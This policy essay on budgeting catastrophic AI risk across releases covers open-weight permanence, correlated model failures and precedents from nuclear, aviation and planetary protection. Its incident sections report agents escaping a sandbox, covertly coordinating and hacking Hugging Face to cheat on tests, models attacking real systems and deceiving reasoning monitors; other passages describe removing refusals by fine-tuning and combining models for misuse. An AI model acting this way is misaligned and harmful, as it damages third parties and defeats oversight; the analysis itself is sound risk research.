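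Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the August report's misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

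The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement therefore gives the rating modest support. The reason they agreed matters more for a budget. If risk is low because models cannot yet do much harm, the estimate stops holding as they improve and should not be applied to the remaining years of a decade. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the risk of losing control of AI is hard to bound with confidence, even over months, because there are no settled methods for measuring it.

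A short assessment period helps with this problem. METR's study of four companies' internal agents covered one month, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a company as much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing a single model when it goes public. The four-company study shows that outsiders can assess several companies over the same period, given enough access, but it did not produce a probability that anyone could count against a risk budget.

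### The case for per-model rules

A model is convenient to regulate because it has an identifiable developer, a set of trained parameters and usually a release date. A regulator can order tests before that date, block the release or fine the company for skipping a required step. A limit on a company's total risk per year is harder to enforce. If the fourth release of the year takes the company over its limit, the company will argue that the third was the dangerous one, or that the regulator overestimated the risk of the first.

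Most of the evidence also comes from tests of particular models, and even Anthropic's company-wide reports depend on these tests. The misalignment analysis in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) centres on two systems, Mythos 5 and Model 2, and covers the company's other models in a short section near the end. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, which saves effort and reduces the incentive to disguise a new model as an update.

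These are good reasons to assess each model separately, but the limit doesn't have to apply per model. A regulator could estimate the risk of each release and count it against the developer's annual budget of 20 in a million. Four releases at 2, 3, 5 and 10 in a million would just fit, although the last is twice the per-release limit. Splitting that last release into two products would gain the developer nothing, since both would count against the same budget. The regulator could still attach its orders to a specific model, owner and date.

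Such an account would be no more accurate than the estimates that go into it, and current ratings of "low" and "very low" are too coarse to separate a risk of 5 in a million from one of 50 in a million. It would also need entries for internal models, which may never have a release date, and for older models still in use, which can keep adding to the risk years after release.

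## Releases that cannot be taken back

Charging each release against an annual budget works well for a model that its developer can switch off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts an OpenAI release that could be reversed with one that can't. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights (trained parameters), and users download the model more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

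A yearly limit is misleading here because a model's risk continues after the year ends. Suppose that all 20 releases in the first year of the running example are open-weight, and each adds a risk of 5 in a million per year for as long as people can use it. Together they use up the industry's annual allowance of 100 in a million, and they use it up again in year two before anyone releases anything new. A regulator who counted only new releases would miss this and could approve another 20 every year. By year ten, 200 public models would carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year, which is as much as the society meant to accept for the whole decade, and stopping new releases would not reduce it.

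### Committed risk

The regulator could instead charge a release for its committed risk, meaning all the future risk that the release fixes in place because nobody can withdraw it. This is the hazard rate summed over the whole time the model stays usable:

committed risk = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hazard rates in the model's first and second years, and T is the last year in which anyone can use the model. The developer chooses T for a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, but nobody chooses T for an open-weight model.

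The hazard rate can rise after release even though the published weights never change. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once one skilled team publishes its altered copy, people with no skill can download and run it. Better tools can also make up for what a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had no knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer.

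Cheaper computing matters most for the largest models, which only well-resourced groups can run and modify today. The price of a given level of skill can fall quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, the average cost was $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

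Other changes lower the rate. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix the flaws that a model can exploit. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and UK AISI treats that lag as time to prepare such defences. An old model's own hazard also falls as attackers move to better models, but the danger may simply have moved to a newer model. If all the better models are closed and well guarded, an old open-weight model could remain an attacker's best choice for years.

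### Two models with the same first-year risk

Suppose two models each carry a risk of 5 in a million in their first year. The first is closed, and its developer withdraws it after that year. The second is public and cannot be withdrawn. The table shows how much risk each adds, in chances per million, under different assumptions about the public model's hazard rate.

| Model | First year | First ten years | All years |
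|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, withdrawn after a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Public, constant hazard | 5 | 50 | Grows by 5 a year |
| Public, hazard falls 10% a year | 5 | 33 | 50 |
| Public, hazard halves every year | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Public, hazard doubles twice, then halves every year | 5 | 55 | 55 |

If the hazard falls by a fixed fraction each year, the committed risk is the first-year risk divided by that fraction. A model whose hazard falls by 10% a year has a committed risk ten times its first-year risk. To fit within a release's share of 5 in a million, its first-year risk could be at most 0.5 in a million.

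Errors in the estimate also do more harm when a release is permanent. Suppose a series of near misses in the first year shows that the hazard is ten times the estimate. The developer of the closed model withdraws it, having exposed society to a risk of 50 in a million. If the public model's hazard stays constant, it keeps adding 50 in a million every year.

### Committed dose in radiation protection

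Radiation protection has long accounted for irreversible exposures. Someone who inhales or swallows radioactive material keeps receiving radiation from it until it decays or leaves the body. Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains that the standard calculation adds up the dose the person will receive from it over a lifetime and counts the total in the year of intake. This total, called the committed dose, covers 50 years for an adult and the years up to age 70 for a child, according to ICRPaedia's *Committed effective dose* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

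The European Nuclear Society's *Annual limit on intake* defines the annual limit as the intake in one year that would produce a committed dose equal to the dose limit. A person who takes in that much uses up the year's allowance at once, even if most of the radiation comes later. The next year starts with a fresh allowance because the later dose has already been counted.

A regulator could treat AI releases the same way and charge each one's full risk to the budget in the year of release. A 50-year cut-off would also give the public model with a constant hazard a finite charge of 250 in a million. That is a quarter of the whole society's budget for the decade, even though the model looks no riskier than its closed rival in its first year.

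The comparison makes a model's future hazard look more predictable than it is. Physicists know how fast a swallowed radioactive substance will decay, and nobody can make it more radioactive, but we don't know how fast a model's hazard will fall or whether it will rise first. A regulator would probably need a default, such as counting every open-weight release at ten times its first-year risk, and could then let developers argue for a lower figure.

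### How long safeguards last

An estimate of first-year risk that relies on a model's refusals will be too low if people can easily remove them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how easily refusals could be removed from 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. An automated grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

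All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of a Llama model that researchers had specially trained to resist such attacks. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than frontier models, and the score measures willingness to help more than the ability to cause a catastrophe. But the result is strong evidence against counting on refusals to last.

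Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from earlier work. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when others attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after fine-tuning. They add that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

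Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, because an attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned. UK AISI names this filtering and a pre-release risk audit with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but Casper and colleagues note that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

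### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

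The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the new release still made far more hacking ability public than K3 had. The 81% success rate is for the model as Moonshot released it, and someone with suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

Refusals may not add much protection. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

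Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface for almost two weeks before the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. During those weeks it could still have withdrawn the model. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, used such an interval more deliberately with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.AI, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to learn about the hazard while it can still choose T. Staging reduces the risk after the last stage only through what the developer learns and fixes beforehand.

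### Stolen models

A developer cannot recall a closed model once its weights are stolen, just as it cannot recall an open-weight one. Even without a break-in, restrictions on who may hold a copy are hard to enforce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's restricted release of LLaMA 1 in 2023 as an example, and notes that users can pass weights to one another over the developer's objections. Leading companies' systems can also be breached. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents broke into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. The incident was not a theft of weights, but someone trying to steal weights would look for stored secrets such as passwords and access keys.

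The committed risk of a closed model should therefore include a term for theft:

committed risk = risk while in service + chance of theft × committed risk of the stolen copy

Suppose the closed model in the example carries a catastrophic risk of 5 in a million during its year of service, and a stolen copy would carry 50 in a million over its lifetime. A 2% chance of theft adds 1 in a million to the closed model's risk, while a 10% chance adds 5 in a million, doubling the total. A stolen copy might reach fewer people than a public one, but those people would be more likely to mean harm.

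Withdrawing a model from service doesn't remove the risk that someone will steal its weights, so a retired model should count against the risk budget until its developer deletes them. The same applies to an internal model that the developer never released.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open-weight models count permanence as a benefit. UK AISI notes that users can depend on a model that no provider can change or discontinue, and it uses open weights in some of its own safety research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents other scientists from reproducing results. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so they don't have to depend on a few closed providers during an attack.

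Supporters also argue that critics overstate the risk by ignoring what attackers could do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues turned this argument into a six-step test of marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the existing risk in a world without open models, estimates the existing defences in that world, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

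Their preliminary analysis rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, and as considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. They gave the low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws. K3.1 Pro's test results show how much has changed since, so the rating needs redoing even if the steps of the analysis are still sensible.

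When used for a budget, the test also has the usual weakness of including rivals' models in its baseline. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, so K3.1 Pro may appear to add little risk, but whoever sets the budget still has to assign the two models' combined risk to someone.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks. If a regulator charges lasting risks in full, it seems fair to credit lasting benefits too, and I think this is right for benefits that make a catastrophe less likely. If a public model has a committed risk of 50 in a million, and defenders who use it reduce the risk from other models by 20 in a million over the same period, the net charge should be 30 in a million.

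Cheaper software and better service in neglected languages are also valuable, but they are already among the society's reasons for accepting a 0.1% risk. Counting them again in favor of individual releases would let the total probability of catastrophe rise above 0.1%.

Even the credit for defence should cover only the protection that open release adds beyond giving vetted defenders access to a closed version. That access could provide some of the same protection, and it could be withdrawn. A regulator might also wait for evidence that the risk has fallen before granting the credit. Supporters of open release could fairly object that this demands stronger proof of benefits than of risks. The standards differ because a regulator can grant a credit late but can't undo a release that it approved based on an overestimate of the benefits. However, defenders go without the model while the regulator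 waits.

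## When models share the same flaws

Adding up the risks of separate releases can greatly overstate the total if the models tend to fail in the same circumstances. For any set of releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between two limits:

largest single risk ≤ cumulative risk ≤ sum of all the risks

Suppose each of the 200 releases in the running example carries a 0.1% risk. If that risk comes entirely from one flaw that they all share, either every model fails or none does, and the cumulative risk is 0.1%. If no two models could fail in the same future, the cumulative risk is 20%. If the models fail independently, it is 18.1%, close to the top of the range. The average number of failing models is 0.2 in all three cases, but shared flaws concentrate the failures in fewer possible futures.

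### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail. Nuclear engineers have studied such failures closely because reactors rely on backups. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million attempts. But the same technician may have serviced both pumps wrongly, or both may contain a part from the same faulty batch.

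The engineer Karl Fleming introduced a simple way to allow for this in the 1970s, the beta-factor method. It splits each pump's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both pumps at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one pump alone:

chance that both fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If β is 10%, both pumps fail about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Analysts estimate β from records of past failures. Without such records for AI, any β for frontier models is a guess.

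The pumps are like the layers of protection around a single model. If a catastrophe requires a model's training, its monitor and its test environment all to fail, a shared flaw makes the catastrophe more likely. Separate releases are different because one failing model is enough to cause a catastrophe. A flaw shared across releases makes it less likely that at least one model fails, but more likely that many fail together.

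In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused many failures at once at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Damage also spread between reactors when hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ventilation pipes into reactor 4's building, which exploded even though that reactor had no fuel in its core.

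Before the Fukushima accident, most risk studies looked at one reactor at a time. Every reactor can look acceptable in such a study, because it leaves out the chance that several will need the same staff, pumps and power on the same day. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare to cool every reactor on a site at once, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since worked on methods for estimating the risk of a whole site.

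### Fewer catastrophes, but larger ones

The table applies the beta-factor method to the 200 releases, again each with a 0.1% risk. β is the share of each release's risk that comes from a flaw they all share. The last column gives the risk limit per release that would keep the total within the society's 0.1% budget.

| β | At least one model fails | All 200 fail together | Limit per release, in a million |
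|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1% | Practically zero | 5 |
| 10% | 16.5% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 9.6% | 0.05% | 10 |
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.09% | 48 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A regulator can't relax the limit much unless almost all the risk is shared. If half of it is shared, the limit only doubles. But the chance of a mass failure jumps as soon as β rises above zero. If the models fail independently (β = 0), the chance that ten or more of the 200 fail is about 2 in 100 trillion.

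Whether a mass failure is worse than the same number of separate failures depends on how harm grows with the number of models that fail at once. If one failing model kills a million people and 200 kill 200 million, expected deaths are about 200,000 in every row. But society might contain one failing model with the help of the others, and have nothing to fall back on if they all fail. If a mass failure killed all eight billion people, expected deaths at a β of 10% would be about 980,000, nearly five times as many. A shared flaw can also do less harm than the number of affected models suggests. If 200 models would all explain how to make the same weapon, an attacker who has asked one gains little from asking the other 199.

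The running example's budget ignores this difference because it counts any event that kills at least a million people as one catastrophe. A regulator could bring the total down from 18.1% to 0.1% by making every developer release the same model. To avoid encouraging this, a society could set a second, stricter ceiling for larger disasters, such as 0.001% for events that kill 100 million people. With a β of 10%, the risk would be ten times that ceiling if a mass failure killed that many people.

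### When the estimates share a flaw

Risks can also be linked because nobody knows how dangerous a whole class of models is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard way of training models has a hidden defect that gives every release a 1% risk of catastrophe. If there is no defect, the releases carry no risk. The average risk per release is 0.1%, as before, but the cumulative risk is

10% × (1 − 0.99^200) ≈ 8.7%

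If each release instead had an independent 10% chance of being defective, the total would again be 18.1%. Averaging the risk before compounding it therefore gives more than twice the right answer when the uncertainty is shared.

The lower figure is harder to reduce by releasing fewer models. Halving the number of releases cuts the total from 18.1% to 9.5% if their risks are independent, but only from 8.7% to 6.3% if they depend on the same unknown defect. With all 200 releases, the society would stay within the 0.1% budget only if the chance of a defect were below about 0.12%. Keeping to such a budget would mostly mean finding the defect or ruling it out, and one good experiment could improve the estimates for all 200 releases.

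### How often language models make the same mistakes

Experiments on ordinary errors give some idea of how alike today's models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

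When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and so did models from the same company, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard. But accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

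A third experiment shows how shared mistakes can undermine a system that relies on variety. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, each employer then used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 employers, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been weak candidates, so the gap may overstate the role of shared mistakes.

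Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether similarity grows with ability. Two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right, so the researchers compared observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

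A score of zero means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and a score of one means complete agreement. The calculation also accounts for how confident each model was in each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, the more capable models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

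These results are good evidence against treating models from different companies as independent, but they don't give a value of β for catastrophes. Wrong answers to exam questions are very different from failures that cause mass death, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because a well-written question often has one wrong answer that seems plausible to everybody. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error, which would make the best models look more alike than they are.

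Even so, the similarity has plausible causes. Developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn the resulting models into useful assistants. Some also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but copying between developers could still explain some of the similarity they found.

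Similarity also weakens the common safeguard of having one AI model check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of others. Every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. If a developer uses a model to look for dangerous behaviour in a similar one, the checking model may therefore miss the same problems as the model it checks.

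### Models that are more dangerous together

Differences between models can create risks too. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how someone could divide a harmful task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't. The strong model does the difficult parts, which look innocent on their own, and the weak model does the easy part that makes the result harmful. In a test of writing code with a deliberate security flaw, one such pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

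That was the most striking pair. Another weak model succeeded about a quarter of the time alone and about half the time with help. Jones and colleagues also used an AI model to judge the results, and the models they tested are now old. The finding still matters for a risk budget because nothing the strong model did would count as a failure in a test of that model alone.

The sum of the risks is an upper limit only if each release's figure includes the harm it makes possible in combination with other models. If developers test each model alone, the true total can exceed the sum. The number of combinations grows faster than the number of models. Two hundred releases form 19,900 pairs. If each pair added a risk of one in 100 million, the pairs together would use about a fifth of the 0.1% budget. Doubling the number of releases to 400 would roughly quadruple that risk, to 0.08%.

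### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI failed together on a large scale while the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They used a flaw in the same system to reach the internet, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the test answers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

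METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased research model working on the same test, so the agents should not be counted as 1,200 independent trials. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

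The agents also influenced each other. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but another posted a message telling it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles the hydrogen that spread between reactors at Fukushima more than the tsunami that hit them all. The agents shared passwords and discoveries, and OpenAI concluded that pooling their work made them far more capable than any one agent, which a risk estimate based on a single agent would have missed.

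The harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The incident shows, unsurprisingly, that many copies of a model can fail together. Whoever sets a budget for the whole industry also needs to know whether models from different developers fail together.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' hacking skills. This OpenAI incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation, but the models had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security problems led to the incidents at Google and the other companies.

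*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that breaches by four companies' models were largely one problem at one supplier, rather than four pieces of evidence that AI is escaping control. The details support this. In Google's tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and a similar coincidence led Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to attack a real business. The testing system therefore clearly had a common-cause failure. This suggests another way for risk estimates to share errors, since a mistake in one supplier's tests could distort the figures that several developers report.

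The supplier's mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not everything they did next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic revised this view after a closer study that included a fourth incident. It identified two flaws in its models' behaviour: they explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

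The second of Anthropic's flaws looks much like one of the causes that OpenAI identified, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. This may be because both companies reward models for completing difficult tasks, but the evidence for a common origin is mixed. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to its research model. Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' biased reasoning, which did not become more frequent during the training runs it examined. Anthropic's agents also never tried to coordinate, so the coordination in the Hugging Face incident may have come from how OpenAI trains agents to work in groups.

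The models also responded differently once they reached real systems. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped after identifying its targets as real. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but carried on. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack. These cases suggest that several developers' models share a tendency to overstep, though to different degrees. Because the cases are a selection of failures, they can't show how common the tendency is.

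The safeguards around a model were not independent of it either. When Anthropic later tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Other safeguards, which the company uses on its public models, would have blocked the attack.

A near miss at one company should change the risk estimates for its rivals more if they have more in common. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance to the hidden defect described above, which makes every release carry a 1% risk. A near miss then occurs, and it was ten times as likely to happen if the defect exists. The observer should raise the chance of a defect to about 53%, which raises the cumulative risk for the next 200 releases from 8.7% to about 46%. If each of the five developers instead had its own separate 10% chance of a defect, the same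 near miss would raise the total from 15% to only 28%, because it would not be evidence about the other four.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. That would be excessive if the causes were unique to OpenAI, as the coordination between agents may have been. But it is sensible to start by assuming that other companies' models share the tendency to pursue a task recklessly, since this has now appeared at more than one company. A developer that wants a lower risk estimate could show that its own models stop when researchers put them in the same situation.

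## How other fields have divided a total risk target

Regulators in older fields have also had to divide a total risk among sources they could not fully count or measure. The scheme most like a catastrophic risk budget did not last, though some others have lasted for decades.

### Aviation

US guidance allows each catastrophic failure condition of an airliner a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a dangerous state that faults in the aircraft's systems can cause, such as a total loss of power to the flight controls, and it is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft.

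The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to British regulators, who needed a standard for the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. For Concorde, they therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to stay below one per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved too laborious. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

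1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the approach in 1982 and kept the same values when it revised its guidance in August 2024.

Campos and colleagues convert one in a billion per flight hour into one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of continuous flight. But that limit applies to a single failure condition, so an aircraft with 100 of them, each at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in 1,142 years of flight. The FAA also says that its probability values are not goals for accident rates.

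No manufacturer could test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers work out which faults would have to coincide and multiply their probabilities. If two independent parts each fail about once in 32,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure each part's failure rate, but they have to check separately for common-cause failures.

The weakest step is the assumed count of 100 catastrophic conditions. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would comply but carry three times the intended risk. Total risk also grows with air traffic, because the limit applies per flight hour. The British derivation assigned 90% of accidents to other causes, but it reserved none of the budget for extra failure conditions or extra flights.

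Other rules make up for this. With narrow exceptions, the FAA's guidance does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the 1960s values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. This safety record is good evidence for the rules as a whole, but much weaker evidence that 100 was the right number.

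### Planetary protection

In the 1960s, scientists worried that microbes carried by spacecraft might spread on Mars before anyone could look for native life there. A single careless mission could contaminate the planet irreversibly. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, first set limits for each spacecraft. In 1964 it called for less than a 0.01% chance that a lander would carry even one living microbe, and at most a 0.003% chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would hit Mars by accident.

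COSPAR then capped the total chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of biological exploration at 0.1%, the same as the budget in the running example. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) dates this limit to a subcommittee's recommendation in 1966, while the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) dates COSPAR's agreement to 1969.

The United States and the Soviet Union each received 0.044%, and all other countries together received 0.012%. Within NASA, a planetary quarantine officer divided the US share among missions based on their type and how many similar flights NASA expected. The two Viking missions to Mars first received 0.0072% each. NASA later raised their combined allowance to 0.02% because earlier Mariner missions had gone well.

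That increase illustrates a mistake that the Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975) warned against. Officials had come to picture the total as a pie from which each mission took a slice and returned any part it did not use. Suppose each flyby has a 0.006% chance of contaminating a planet, which is within its limit of 0.01%. Twenty such flights carry a combined risk of about 0.12%, which exceeds the total. But if officials restore each flight's allowance after it ends safely, the total never shrinks and the flights can continue indefinitely. The institute compared this to playing Russian roulette repeatedly and treating each survival as proof that the last round carried no risk.

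Likewise, a developer whose first ten AI models cause no catastrophe has still used ten releases' worth of the budget, because the budget limits the probability of catastrophe as judged in advance. Good results can justify a lower risk estimate for the next model, but they do not restore the budget already used.

The institute also found that a probability limit can discourage people from learning about danger. A mission manager who discovered that the risk was higher than planned might have to make a costly correction, and later missions might face tighter limits. An AI developer that would lose part of its allowance after a worrying test result has a similar reason not to run the test.

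### Why COSPAR gave up its total

COSPAR's scheme relied on a calculation that multiplied several factors:

chance of contamination = microbes aboard after sterilisation × chance of surviving the journey × chance of reaching the surface × chance of release × chance of growing there

Engineers could measure or model most of these, but they had little basis for estimating how likely an Earth microbe was to grow on Mars. According to the National Research Council, estimates of that chance varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. A mission could be well inside its allowance or far outside it, depending on which estimate NASA used.

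*A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) recommended that NASA abandon the numerical total. It reported that a committee of the US Space Science Board had strongly condemned using such probabilities. The committee had still supplied a figure of less than one in 100 trillion for growth on the outer planets, solely so that missions could show mathematically that they complied. By then the calculation did little more than confirm what the scientists already believed.

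The shares also depended on a forecast of future missions. One study from 1965 assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters, and another from 1967 expected 64 flights towards Mars by 2000. An equal division among 64 flights would have given each about 16 in a million. By 1981, however, NASA had postponed further exploration of Mars until the 1990s. Planners had kept the shares small to allow for dozens of flights, so the shares were stricter than necessary.

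COSPAR also could not make a superpower keep to its share. *Planetary Contamination II*, published in 1967, argued that COSPAR's recommendations and US policy should take account of how the Soviet Union was actually exploring Mars and Venus. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in their reply *Contamination of Mars*, summarised the paper as arguing that Soviet spacecraft might already have exposed both planets to Earth's microbes. If one party may have used up the whole budget, the others gain little by staying within their shares.

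In 1984 COSPAR replaced the total with categories based on the type of mission and its destination. A Mars lander that isn't looking for life now has to be about as clean as the Viking landers were before their final sterilisation, with no more than 300,000 bacterial spores. Engineers can estimate that number by swabbing the spacecraft and growing what they find. The National Research Council points out that a cleanliness standard meant to keep contamination unlikely still contains a hidden assumption about microbial growth. The time limits in the rules also now restart with each mission, so no total covers all missions.

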